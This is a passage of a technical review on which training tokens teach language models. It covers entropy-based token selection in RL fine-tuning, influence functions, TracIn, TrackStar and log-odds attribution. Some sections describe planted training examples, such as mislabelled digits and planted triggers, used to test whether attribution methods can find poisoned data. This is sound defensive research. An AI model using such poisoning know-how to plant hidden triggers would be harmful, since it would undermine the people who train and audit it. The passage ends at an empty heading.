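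But neither method clearly repeated its original success. With 16 steps, training on the top 20% of tokens never beat training on all of them. With 2 steps, damping helped slightly on HiTab but lowered scores by 5 points on maths and 7 on Countdown. The maths comparison is a little unfair to damping because it used both remedies with α = 0.3, while Yang and colleagues recommend one remedy at a time and α = 0.1 for maths. The comparison between high- and low-entropy tokens is also inconsistent. On maths, the two sets tied with 2 steps and separated with 16, but on Countdown they separated with 2 and tied with 16. Clipping seems to change which tokens dominate, but that doesn't yet explain why each method worked in its original setting.

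The same paper shows that gradient size leaves out direction. An update computed from fresh answers in a single step was 98% as long as the ordinary clipped update from stale answers, but the main directions of the two differed by about 47 degrees on average. The paper also measured the gradient from tokens with a probability below 0.2, which was about four times as long as the full gradient and closely aligned with it. That alignment is weak evidence that these tokens were useful, since a group with such large gradients largely determines the direction of the full gradient.

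### What a random fifth can do

As with distillation, the success of training on the top 20% of tokens is weak evidence that those tokens matter if random tokens do just as well. Li, Wu and colleagues (*Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, 2026) tested this by training Qwen3-8B-Base on a random 20% of tokens. In a first set of runs, the model scored 42.6%, compared with 43.6% when trained on all tokens.

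There is a simple reason for this. The average gradient of a random fifth of the tokens equals the full gradient, apart from sampling noise. Li and colleagues estimate the cosine between the two as

1 / √(1 + 4V / (T · ‖g‖²))

where T is the number of tokens, V is their average squared gradient length, and g is the full gradient. Suppose so much cancels out that the full gradient is only 1% as long as a typical token's. With 250,000 tokens, the cosine is still about 0.93.

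Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with more data and added other selections. Some were based on attention entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens at a given position. It is only weakly related to the entropy of the model's prediction. The average here covers four maths benchmarks, including AIME:

| Tokens trained on | AIME | Average |
|---|---|---|
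| All | 5.8% | 34.4% |
| Random 20% | 8.1% | 33.7% |
| Top 20% by prediction entropy | 1.8% | 34.4% |
| Bottom 20% by attention entropy | 5.6% | 31.7% |
| Top 20% by attention entropy | 4.6% | 22.1% |

The averages for training on all tokens, random tokens and tokens with high prediction entropy differ by no more than repeated runs do. So at this model size, selecting tokens by prediction entropy had no clear overall advantage over selecting them at random, and it did much worse on AIME. Wang and colleagues also found little benefit at 8 billion parameters. They found large gains at 14 and 32 billion, but none of these studies compared high-entropy tokens with random ones at those sizes.

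The choice of tokens still mattered in other ways. Training on the 20% with the lowest prediction entropy taught the model almost nothing, and its answers shrank to nearly zero length. Training on the first fifth of each answer also failed, while training on the last fifth worked better but was still far worse than training on all tokens.

The tokens with high attention entropy had large gradients whose direction kept changing. Five of the eight runs trained on only these tokens collapsed. The other three averaged 12.3% on AIME, about twice the score from training on all tokens. The large gradients therefore seem to have contained something useful, but the model could not reliably learn it from these tokens alone. Averaging only the successful runs exaggerates the benefit, and Li and colleagues treat those runs only as a diagnostic.

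Li and colleagues also selected tokens by the size of their loss. The model gradually improved on every benchmark when trained on the 20% of tokens with the largest losses in each answer, but its scores stayed close to zero when it was trained on the 20% with the smallest. This doesn't directly support treating surprisal as a measure of importance, because the loss here is a different quantity. In the standard DAPO objective, the size of a token's loss is its advantage times its probability ratio, apart from clipping. The advantage is the same throughout an answer, so the tokens with the largest losses are mostly those whose probability has risen most since the model wrote them. At the first step on a new batch, all the ratios are 1, so every token in an answer has a loss of the same size.

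This loss also doesn't measure gradient size. Two tokens in the same answer can have equal losses even when one has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.10, and their gradients at the logits then differ by a factor of at least 60. The experiment shows that this ranking separates useful sets of tokens from nearly useless ones, but it can't show whether surprising tokens teach more than predictable ones.

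### Which comparisons the studies made

All of these experiments concern the target role, because the dropped tokens stayed in the text as context. The studies differ in what they compared the chosen tokens with:

| Study | Random tokens | Random tokens matched for frequency | Tokens outside the selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | No | No | Bottom 80%, smallest model |
| Lv and colleagues | No | No | Bottom 80% and 90%, smallest model |
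| Yang and colleagues | No | No | Left out the likely tokens |
| *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* | No | No | Bottom 80%, all tasks |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Not in the main results | Opposite 20% for entropy and loss |

When a model does well after training on only the top 20% of tokens, those tokens are enough under that training recipe, but the others could have taught it a great deal too.

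A frequency-matched selection would test the claim about branching points more directly. Entropy is high on average where the model writes "wait", but in some places the model is almost certain to write it. We could count how often each token type, such as "wait" or "suppose", appears in the top 20%, then train on the same number of occurrences of each, chosen without regard to entropy. If that worked just as well, the benefit would come from which words were selected rather than from the model's uncertainty when it wrote them.

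## What do influence functions add to gradient size?

A gradient norm is computed for one token and one model, but what the token taught the model also depends on which behaviour we want to explain. A sentence about Canberra might help a model a lot with Australian geography and not at all with arithmetic, and a single number for the sentence can't represent both effects.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, define the most common kind of influence as a function of a training example and a test example, which is often called the query. For a language model, the query can be a prompt with a completion, and the behaviour to explain is then the model's loss on the completion.

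### The effect of one step on a query

Let L* be the query's loss and g* its gradient, and let g be the gradient of one training token. A step of SGD on that token alone moves the parameters by −ηg. For any small move Δ, the query's loss changes by about g* · Δ, so the step changes it by

change in L* ≈ −η · (g* · g) = −η · ‖g*‖ · ‖g‖ · cos(g*, g)

The approximation works well for small steps. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, and found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss.

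Apart from the learning rate, a token's effect on the query in one step is the product of the lengths of their two gradients and the cosine of the angle between them. The lengths set the upper bound on the effect. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed, so it determines how much of the token's gradient affects the query and whether it helps or harms.

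A model with only two parameters, a and b, is enough to show the difference. Whenever a text asks for Australia's capital, the model gives "Canberra" a probability of σ(a) and "Sydney" the rest, where σ is the sigmoid function. It gives a locker number a probability of σ(b) of starting with 7. At the moment a is 0, so the two cities are equally likely, and b is −2.2, so "7" has a probability of 0.1. The query is "Australia's capital city is", completed with "Canberra", and its gradient is (−0.5, 0). With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on each of three training tokens has these effects:

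| Training token | Loss | Gradient | Norm | Cosine | Change in query's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "7" in a locker number | 2.30 | (0, −0.9) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "Canberra" as the capital | 0.69 | (−0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | −0.025 |
| "Sydney" as the capital | 0.69 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | −1 | +0.025 |

The "7" has the highest loss and the longest gradient but no effect, because the query's loss doesn't depend on b. "Canberra" and "Sydney" have equal losses and gradient norms, yet one helps and the other does the same amount of harm. If the query were another locker number starting with 7, only the "7" would have any effect.

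### Removing an example from a finished model

The dot product describes one step from one set of parameters. Influence functions, which come from statistics, instead estimate how the finished model would change if one training example had counted slightly more or less.

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, set out the standard derivation. Suppose training has found parameters that minimise the average loss over n examples, so the gradient of that average is zero. Now give example i a little extra weight ε. The minimum moves by some small Δ, and the gradient at the new minimum must also be zero:

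H · Δ + ε · g_i ≈ 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes the curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Solving for Δ gives −ε · H⁻¹g_i, and the query's loss therefore changes by about −ε · g*ᵀH⁻¹g_i. Removing the example altogether means setting ε to −1/n, which raises the query's loss by about

g*ᵀ H⁻¹ g_i / n

The only new factor is H⁻¹, but it can reverse a ranking. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 1), and two training examples have gradients of (1, 0) and (0, 0.2). Their dot products with the query are 1 and 0.2. If the curvature is 20 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second, dividing by it gives 0.05 and 0.4, so the example with the smaller gradient is eight times as influential. This happens because many other texts constrain the first parameter tightly, so removing one hardly moves it,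 while few constrain the second.

Large neural networks don't satisfy the assumptions behind this formula. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers rarely train them to a minimum, and that the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The usual remedy, damping, adds a constant to the curvature in every direction so that the inverse exists. But the result no longer estimates the effect of retraining without the example.

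Grosse and colleagues treat their scores as estimates of how the model would respond if it had to stay close to its trained parameters. They expect the scores to miss larger reorganisations, such as the formation of a new circuit. They can't compute the Hessian, H, exactly, because it has 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters. Their approximation, EK-FAC, treats the layers as independent and approximates each layer's part of H with much smaller matrices.

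Influence scores still depend on the order of phrases, which gradient size alone would probably miss. Grosse and colleagues found that a training sequence's influence falls almost to zero when its key phrases appear in the opposite order from the query's. The reversed sequence has mostly the same words, and there is no obvious reason for its gradient to be much smaller.

### Adding up the steps of training

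An influence function uses gradients from the finished model, which can be small even for text that taught the model a lot early on. Pruthi and colleagues' method, TracIn, instead adds up the one-step effects over the whole of training:

TracIn = Σ η_t · (g*_t · g_t), summed over the steps t that used the example

Both gradients come from the parameters at step t. In practice, training saves the parameters at only a few checkpoints, so the sum runs over those. For the digit network, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched the full sum better than scores from the last checkpoint did. The last checkpoint had less information because gradients were small late in training.

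TracIn and influence functions can disagree even when both are accurate. Suppose a corpus contains a thousand copies of a sentence. Removing one copy would change almost nothing, so its influence function score is tiny. TracIn credits every copy whose gradient lowered the query's loss at the time, even though the other copies could have lowered it too. Which method to use depends on whether we want to know how a copy changed the model during training or how the model would differ without it.

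The main quantitative test of TracIn says less about this than it seems to. Pruthi and colleagues gave a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training pictures wrong labels and ranked all the pictures by their influence on their own loss. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled pictures, while the top fifth from influence functions contained less than half. But when an example is its own query, the cosine is always 1 and TracIn reduces to

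Σ η_t · ‖g_t‖²

which is just gradient size. The test confirms that mislabelled pictures have large gradients, as Mindermann and colleagues also found. It can't show whether TracIn connects a training example to the right query.

### Influence scores for single tokens

These formulas work for any loss term, including the loss on a single token. Grosse and colleagues use a shortcut to compute separate scores for a token as a target and as an input.

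Let v be the query's gradient after the curvature correction, pointing in the direction that makes the completion more likely. The target score of a training token is the dot product of v with the gradient of that token's log-probability. A dot product with a gradient is a rate of change, so nobody has to compute the token's gradient at all. Grosse and colleagues move the parameters a small distance α along v, from θ to θ′, and measure

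target score ≈ (log p(token | θ′) − log p(token | θ)) / α

With α = 0.01, for example, the move might raise the probability of "hydrogen" in a training passage from 0.600 to 0.606 and leave that of "plumbing" unchanged. Their scores would then be about 1.0 and 0. Running the model over the passage once with each set of parameters gives the scores of all the target tokens in the passage. Mindermann and colleagues' reducible holdout loss relies on a similar symmetry.

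For the input score, they multiply the token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the network's input, by 1 + ε. They calculate how fast the log-probability of the whole passage changes with ε at θ and at θ′, then divide the difference between the two rates by α. The score measures how strengthening the token as an input would change what the model learns about the query from the passage.

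Neither score measures the effect of deleting the token. Deleting "hydrogen" from "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen" would remove both a prediction target and an input, and would leave "and" directly after "of". The target score keeps the word as an input. The input score extrapolates from a tiny change in the embedding to its complete removal, but the network may respond differently to a large change. Adding the two scores wouldn't solve this, because each is calculated with the token's other role unchanged. Both scores also cover only the parameters in the network's MLP layers, which process each position separately, and treat its attention layers as fixed. Grosse and colleagues illustrate the token scores with examples, not with retraining experiments.

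Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, define influence between tokens without a Hessian. They start from the trained model and sample many nearby parameter settings, favouring those that fit the training data well. At each setting, they record the loss on every token. The influence of training token i on query token j is

−Cov(loss on i, loss on j)

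The minus sign is there because giving more weight to i would lower the loss on j if the two losses tend to rise and fall together. For models that satisfy the classical assumptions, the leading term of this covariance is the classical formula, g*ᵀH⁻¹g_i. The covariance also includes effects that a straight-line approximation leaves out.

In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the pairs of tokens with the most strongly correlated losses included "She" and the French "elle", "3" and "three", and "objectives" and "goals". Gradient norms couldn't have revealed these pairs, because they measure each token separately.

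However, these scores cover each token only as a prediction target. They relate the loss on one token to the loss on another, so a word's contribution as context appears only through its effect on later losses, and the scores don't separate it from the contributions of neighbouring words. For these examples, Kreer and colleagues also varied only the attention weights, which Grosse and colleagues left out. The two sets of token scores describe different parts of a network, so we shouldn't expect them to match.

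### Large gradients that rank high for every query

Gradient size can decide the ranking even with a query, because the token's gradient norm is still a factor in the dot product. Suppose an outlier has a gradient norm of 20 and a cosine of 0.1 with the query, while a typical, relevant example has a gradient norm of 1 and a cosine of 0.9. The outlier's score is more than twice as high, and it will be high for most other queries too.

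Barshan and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and found the five most influential training pictures for each of 10,000 test pictures. The 50,000 selections included only 4,869 different pictures, which were often mislabelled or unusual. The model gave their labels an average probability of 0.511.

Their remedy, RelatIF, divides an example's influence by a measure of its effect on the model as a whole. One version is

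g*ᵀ H⁻¹ g_i / √(g_iᵀ H⁻¹ g_i)

Doubling g_i doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the length of g_i no longer matters. The result is a cosine, measured after the curvature correction, times a factor that depends only on the query. With RelatIF, the top-five lists contained about 26,430 different pictures, whose labels had an average probability of 0.928. Kreer and colleagues do nearly the same thing when they replace the covariance with a correlation, because the variance of a token's loss is roughly g_iᵀH⁻¹g_i.

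Normalising changes what influence measures. Barshan and colleagues also retrained a digit classifier without the single most influential example for each of 100 queries. Removing the examples chosen by ordinary influence changed the parameters and the training losses about ten times as much as removing RelatIF's choices, so the outliers did have large effects. RelatIF finds examples that are specific to a query. These can be more helpful as explanations, but they didn't necessarily do the most to produce the prediction.

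### TrackStar and pretraining data

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) ran into the same problem with an 8-billion-parameter model in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. Their method, TrackStar, searches all 365 million passages of the model's training corpus for those that most influenced an answer, such as "Detroit" for the city where Cadillac was founded. It rescales each passage's gradient parameter by parameter, compresses it to about 65,000 numbers, corrects for curvature and scales it to length 1. The curvature correction also gives less weight to gradient components that many queries share, such as those produced by a question template's wording.

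To measure a passage's effect, they trained the finished model on it for one more step and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. They also checked how high each ranking placed the first passage that stated the fact. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by that position, so it would be 1 if such a passage always came first.

| Ranking method | Mean reciprocal rank | Average change in answer's probability |
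|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | +2.11% |
| BM25, a keyword search | 0.687 | +0.83% |

Dividing the gradient by its norm made by far the biggest difference. Without this step, the search often returned long, irrelevant passages, because a passage's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients and tends to be larger for longer passages.

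The cosine also found the passages with larger effects, which is odd. The dot product is supposed to predict the effect of a training step, so dividing it by the gradients' lengths ought to make the prediction worse. Chang and colleagues note this and conclude that normalising removes noise. Some of that noise may come from the random compression, which adds an error to each dot product that grows with the lengths of the gradients. Among hundreds of millions of passages, those with the longest gradients could then reach the top of the ranking by chance.

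Normalising a passage's gradient doesn't normalise the gradients of its tokens, so tokens with long gradients still largely determine the direction of the sum. A phrase that occurs many times can also determine it. When the model wrongly answered that "Présent" is in English, one of the top passages was a web page that repeated a notice many times about which languages an entry was available in. The top passage for Cadillac and Detroit was an advertisement for a gaming podcast.

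The keyword search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but those passages changed the model's answer less. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, one training step on a sentence known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for sentences TrackStar selected. A passage that doesn't state the fact can still raise the probability of "Germany" by mentioning German orchestras or by making the word more likely in general. However, a step added at the end of training measures a passage's effect on the finished model, not its effect when the model first trained on it.

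### Do the scores predict what happens after retraining?

Researchers usually test influence scores against retraining with the linear datamodeling score, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes. They train many models on random subsets of the data, predict each model's loss on a query by adding up the influence scores of the examples in its subset, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. For example, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 versions of GPT-2, each trained on half of the blocks in a small Wikipedia corpus.

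On CIFAR-10, Kreer and colleagues found that their Bayesian scores and EK-FAC did about equally well on this test, and both consistently beat the plain gradient dot product. The curvature correction therefore seems to help. When they fine-tuned a language model with 14 million parameters, the Bayesian scores did worse than EK-FAC. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling good parameter settings for language models.

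The test is a simplification because it adds up the scores of individual examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that related examples can have a much larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. The effect of removing a single example is also hard to measure because it depends heavily on the random choices made in retraining, as Sindlinger and colleagues point out. Both problems would probably be worse for a single token, whose effect is even smaller.

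Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influential examples contain what the model needed to learn. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself") or a fact about two named things. They then trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, some with the sentences that had the property and others without them. For test items that only the models trained with those sentences got right, they checked whether three gradient-based methods gave the sentences high scores. On average, the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they didn't always have the property itself. How often they did depended on the property, model size and method.

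A top-ranked sentence without the property isn't necessarily a mistake. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models learned a rare construction, as in "a beautiful five days", from related patterns after researchers removed every instance of it. A method that ranked only exact instances highly would miss that kind of learning.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, got a much worse result for TrackStar. Their method briefly trains one version of the model towards a generated text and another away from it, then ranks training texts by how much their losses differ between the two. On a GPT-2-style model trained on Wikipedia, one step on the ten top-ranked texts changed the probability of the generated text by 78% with their method, 57% with BM25 and 9% with TrackStar, the same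 as with ten random texts.

The comparison puts TrackStar at a disadvantage in two ways. Berdoz and colleagues left out the part of its curvature correction that depends on the queries, and they counted both increases and decreases in probability as success. The second choice favours texts with large gradients, which change many probabilities, while TrackStar is designed to ignore gradient length. But this can't fully explain the results, because BM25 doesn't use gradients and still did well.

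They also took a different model, trained on novels and other books, and retrained it from scratch without the top-ranked texts. The loss on the generated text rose most when they removed the texts their own method ranked highest. This is the right kind of experiment, but it covered only four generated texts.

### Do the methods agree with one another?

Methods that measure the same thing should produce similar rankings. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models, which they fine-tuned on five tasks. Four methods used gradients, and the others used the model's internal activations, separate text-embedding models or word overlap.

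Rankings from gradients had almost no correlation with rankings from text embeddings, so a text can closely resemble a query without having a gradient that points the same way. The gradient methods mostly agreed on which training texts resembled one another. But adding the Hessian produced rankings that had almost no correlation with those from plain gradient similarity.

Schoenegger and Roth argue that such methods may still be interchangeable for some purposes, because one method's scores could often predict which of two texts the other would rank higher. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they fitted a separate model for each query, with a single weight that could be positive or negative. Two exactly opposite rankings would therefore count as perfectly predictable. If the weight is positive for some queries and negative for others, predictability can be high while the average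 correlation is close to zero, and the two methods would often disagree about whether a text helped or harmed.

The study can't show which method is right, because it compares the methods with each other and not with retraining. The choice of parameters matters too. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) reports that gradients from the middle attention layers often give more reliable influence estimates than those from the embedding layer. An influence score therefore depends on the curvature approximation, the normalisation and the layers used, as well as on the token and the query.

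### Grouping tokens by gradient direction

Gradient directions can also be informative without a query. Michaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, computed a small language model's gradient for each of thousands of token occurrences, scaled the gradients to the same length and grouped the tokens whose gradients pointed in similar directions. One group consisted of numbers that continued a numerical sequence, and another of line breaks in text with fixed-width lines.

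Tokens in such a group probably rely on some of the same mechanisms in the network, since a small training step that lowers the loss on one should lower it on the others. The groups don't show which tokens the model learned those mechanisms from. Michaud and colleagues used only tokens that the model already predicted well, with losses below 0.1, so ranking by loss or gradient size would have put all of them near the bottom. The directions of their small gradients were still enough to sort them by what the model had to know to predict them.

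## Can a token the model already predicts well have taught it something?

If the finished model predicts a token well, the token's gradient on that model is small. The token may have been easy from the start, or the model may have learned to predict it during training, in which case its gradient was much larger earlier in training.

Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.05 early in training, in "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and 0.99 at the end. The gradient at the logits is roughly proportional to 1 − p, so we can follow that factor and compare it with the one for the first digit of a stranger's locker number, which the model never learns to predict:

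| Probability of "Canberra" | Loss on "Canberra" | 1 − p for "Canberra" | 1 − p for the locker digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The factor for "Canberra" falls 95-fold. It starts slightly larger than the locker digit's and ends 90 times smaller. So ranking tokens by their final gradients puts "Canberra", which the model learned, far below the locker digit, which it couldn't learn.

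Influence scores have the same problem, because they multiply the training token's gradient by the query's. Suppose the query is a question about Australia's capital, and the final gradient of "Canberra" has a cosine of 0.9 with the query's gradient, while the locker digit's has a cosine of only 0.02. Other things being equal, the locker digit still gets twice the score (0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018, against 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 for "Canberra").

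### Planted digits

Barshan and colleagues had already noticed that influence functions favour outliers with high loss. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, seem to have been the first to state clearly that the same methods also overlook influential examples with low loss. They called this the low-loss penalty.

They trained image classifiers to tell frogs from aeroplanes, using 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 and 150 handwritten zeros from the MNIST digit dataset, which they labelled as aeroplanes. A classifier trained without the zeros had no good way to label a digit, and called 47.5% of new zeros frogs. A classifier trained with them called every new zero an aeroplane, so the planted zeros had clearly caused the change.

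Hammoudeh and Lowd then used a new picture of a zero as the query and ranked the training pictures with four standard methods, including influence functions and TracIn. None of the methods consistently ranked planted zeros in the top five, and influence functions ranked frogs there. The zeros were so easy to learn that their losses were usually several orders of magnitude smaller than those of the other pictures, and their gradients were correspondingly small.

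Methods that used gradients from throughout training did better than those that used only the finished model, because they included steps at which the zeros still had high loss. But the median loss on the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude within a single pass through the data, so the credit TracIn gave a zero depended heavily on when in that pass the model happened to train on it.

Hammoudeh and Lowd fixed this by dividing every gradient by its length, so that only direction counted. All the methods then consistently ranked planted zeros in the top five. They measured the improvement by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if all 150 zeros come first and about 0.015 if the order is random. The area grew up to 25-fold, and since it can't exceed 1, the method that gained the most must have started at 0.04 or less, not far above random.

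The low scores may have been accurate estimates of what each zero did by itself. Removing one zero would probably have changed little, because the other 149 taught the same thing. But Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested groups, using CIFAR-10 pictures with nothing planted among them. They removed the highest-ranked pictures from the training data, retrained the classifier, and measured how often it misclassified the query. Removing the pictures ranked highest by normalised gradients increased misclassification at least as much as removing those ranked highest by the original scores, whatever fraction they removed.

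### Facts the model already knew

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem in language models, called saturation. If a model already knows a fact before fine-tuning, sentences that state it produce almost no gradient during fine-tuning, so TracIn has almost nothing to measure.

They therefore tested TracIn on facts that a model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. TracIn still did worse than BM25, the keyword search, at finding sentences that stated each fact, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.49 against 0.78. On invented facts about numbered entities, which the model couldn't have known, TracIn always ranked a correct sentence first, while BM25 scored 0.88.

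This fits the saturation account, but the invented facts also shared fewer words with the queries, which put BM25 at a disadvantage. TracIn's scores are upper limits, because it only had to rank a short list that included all the correct sentences.

### Taking the factor out of each token

Even after we normalise a document's gradient, a token with a probability of 0.99 contributes very little to it compared with less predictable tokens, although it may be the token that states the fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) corrected this imbalance at the level of individual tokens in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*.

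They replaced the ordinary loss, −log p, with the negative log-odds:

−log( p / (1 − p) )

If a small change in the parameters raises p by dp, the ordinary loss falls by dp/p and the log-odds loss falls by dp/(p(1 − p)). Therefore

gradient of ordinary loss = (1 − p) · gradient of log-odds loss

The log-odds gradient points in the same direction as the ordinary gradient, but it doesn't shrink as the model becomes confident. Its length at the logits is always between about 1 and 1.41. When the model gave "tea" a probability of 0.60, "coffee" 0.30 and "toast" 0.10, the ordinary gradient was (−0.40, +0.30, +0.10). Dividing by 0.40 gives the log-odds gradient, (−1, +0.75, +0.25).

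Yu and colleagues used this loss only to compute attribution scores. The models themselves trained on the ordinary loss.

### A benchmark of invented facts

To test the change, they built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT). They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on documents about invented facts, so it could have learned the answers only from those documents.

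In one task, the model learned about invented functions that each return a single value for every input, such as f2, which always returns v2. Another language model wrote between 1 and 50 documents about each of 50 functions, in styles such as a tutorial or a set of software tests. The queries, such as "The output of f2(67) is", used wording and inputs that didn't appear in these documents. A harder version added an equal number of distractors, single lines that used the query's exact wording but were about other functions.

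In a separate task, the model learned rules for sending objects to a "Cedar" or "Birch" queue. For example, a suitcase with a red strap might go to Birch, whatever its other properties.

The measure was recall. If N documents taught the fact in a query, recall is the share of them that a method ranked in its top N.

### How averaging hides the evidence

A document's score is normally the average of its tokens' scores. Yu and colleagues found that only a few tokens carry the relevant evidence and the rest dilute it.

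Suppose a document has 240 tokens, and five of them state the answer. With log-odds gradients, each of these five adds 1 to the document's total, while each of the other 235 randomly adds or subtracts about 0.1. Together, the irrelevant tokens typically shift the total by about 1.5 in either direction (0.1 · √235 ≈ 1.5), so the 5 points from the answer stand out.

The ordinary loss multiplies each token's score by 1 − p. If p is 0.99 for the answer tokens and 0.50 for the rest, the answer adds only 0.05 in total, while the irrelevant tokens typically add or subtract about 0.8. Keeping just the ten highest-scoring tokens wouldn't help, because the answer tokens score 0.01 each and wouldn't be among them.

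Yu and colleagues tried both changes with the plain dot product of gradients. With 50 documents per function and as many distractors, recall was 0.01 with neither change, no better than chance. It rose to 0.30 when they averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, to 0.35 when they used log-odds gradients on all tokens, and to 1.00 when they did both.

These are the averages over different numbers of documents per fact:

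| Scoring method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Queue rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, average of all tokens | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary loss, top ten tokens | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Log-odds, average of all tokens | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Log-odds, sum of all tokens | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Log-odds, top ten tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.31 |

Changing the loss was enough when there were no distractors, but when there were, much of the remaining problem came from document length. A distractor had about 12 tokens and a real document about 240, so averaging divided the real document's total score by a number about 20 times as large. Summing the log-odds scores instead raised recall from 0.05 to 0.85.

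With the ordinary loss, normalising each document's whole gradient, as Hammoudeh and Lowd did with pictures, raised average recall on the function task only from 0.07 to 0.08. So the low-loss penalty was evidently acting on tokens within each document.

In one example from the queue task, a document that taught the relevant rule ranked 1,499th out of 1,500 with the ordinary loss and 12th with log-odds. The highest-scoring tokens changed from the names of objects to words such as "Birch". A vanishing gradient on the answer alone would give a score near zero, so other tokens must have pushed the document almost to the bottom. This improvement was far from typical, since average recall on the queue task was still only 0.31 after both changes.

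These token scores split the gradient by position, so a high score at "Birch" doesn't show how much the loss on "Birch" itself taught the model.

### Why earlier checkpoints and curvature didn't solve it

Using gradients from earlier in training did not let TracIn avoid the problem, even though the problem is partly one of timing. When Yu and colleagues ran TracIn with eight checkpoints, average recall on the function task was only 0.21 with the ordinary loss, compared with 1.00 with log-odds. The checkpoints were evenly spaced and the loss fell quickly, so most of them may have come after the model had learned the facts.

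*Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) gets the timing right more directly, by recording a compressed gradient for each example at the moment the model trains on it. This added only 2.6% to the fine-tuning time of a billion-parameter model. But in tests with planted triggers and wrong labels, gradient attribution was no better at finding the planted examples than gradient norms or the similarity of internal activations. So it isn't clear that recording gradients during training makes attribution much more accurate.

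Influence functions can in principle offset the shrinkage, because they divide the gradient by the curvature. If a model's only parameter is the log-odds of "Canberra", the gradient has size 1 − p and the curvature is p(1 − p). Their ratio is 1/p, which is about 1 when the model is confident. Damping brings the shrinkage back by adding a constant to the curvature. If the constant is 0.1, the ratio at p = 0.99 is 0.01/0.11, or about 0.09. Yu and colleagues used almost no damping in EK-FAC on this benchmark, which may help explain why it scored 0.59 on the function task with the ordinary loss, far above the plain dot product. But its score fell to 0.06 with distractors.

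The penalty is clearest in a method called TRAK, which uses log-odds gradients but then multiplies each document's score by a weight, 1 minus the average probability of its tokens. This restores the ordinary loss's factor. The model had memorised the real documents, so their weights were only 0.007 to 0.009. The distractors had weights of 0.17 to 0.20, probably because each contained a function name and a number that the model couldn't predict. TRAK therefore ranked a distractor first for every query.

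### Removing the highest-ranked text and retraining

Yu and colleagues also tested log-odds on real facts, using Akyürek and colleagues' data. They chose 50 facts that a 300-million-parameter model had learned in fine-tuning, removed 11,522 of the 1.56 million training examples, and fine-tuned the model again with eight random seeds. Without any removal, retrained models got 86% of the 50 facts right. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points:

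| How they chose the examples to remove | Original score | Log-odds score |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 |
| Gradient dot product | 7 | 22 |

Averaging only the top ten tokens made little further difference. The gain from log-odds is stronger evidence than the recall figures because it comes from training the model without the examples.

The result also makes it harder to say where a fact came from. Removing every sentence annotated as stating one of the 50 facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Removing BM25's choices, which included 76% of those sentences, lowered it by 15, so the model evidently relied on other text too. When Yu and colleagues removed the examples that TRAK chose with log-odds, accuracy also fell by 12 points on other facts of the same kind, such as other people's birthplaces when the original fact was a birthplace. Some of those examples had probably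 taught the model how to answer that kind of question rather than the fact itself.

*TRAK* (2023), which introduced the method, reports that the weight Yu and colleagues dropped was critical to the method's predictive performance. The two findings may be compatible. That weight, 1 − p, is part of the gradient, so it could help predict how a model responds to modest, random changes in its training data. It could still be harmful when we want to find a whole group of examples that taught the model something it now knows well.

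### How far the benchmark result goes

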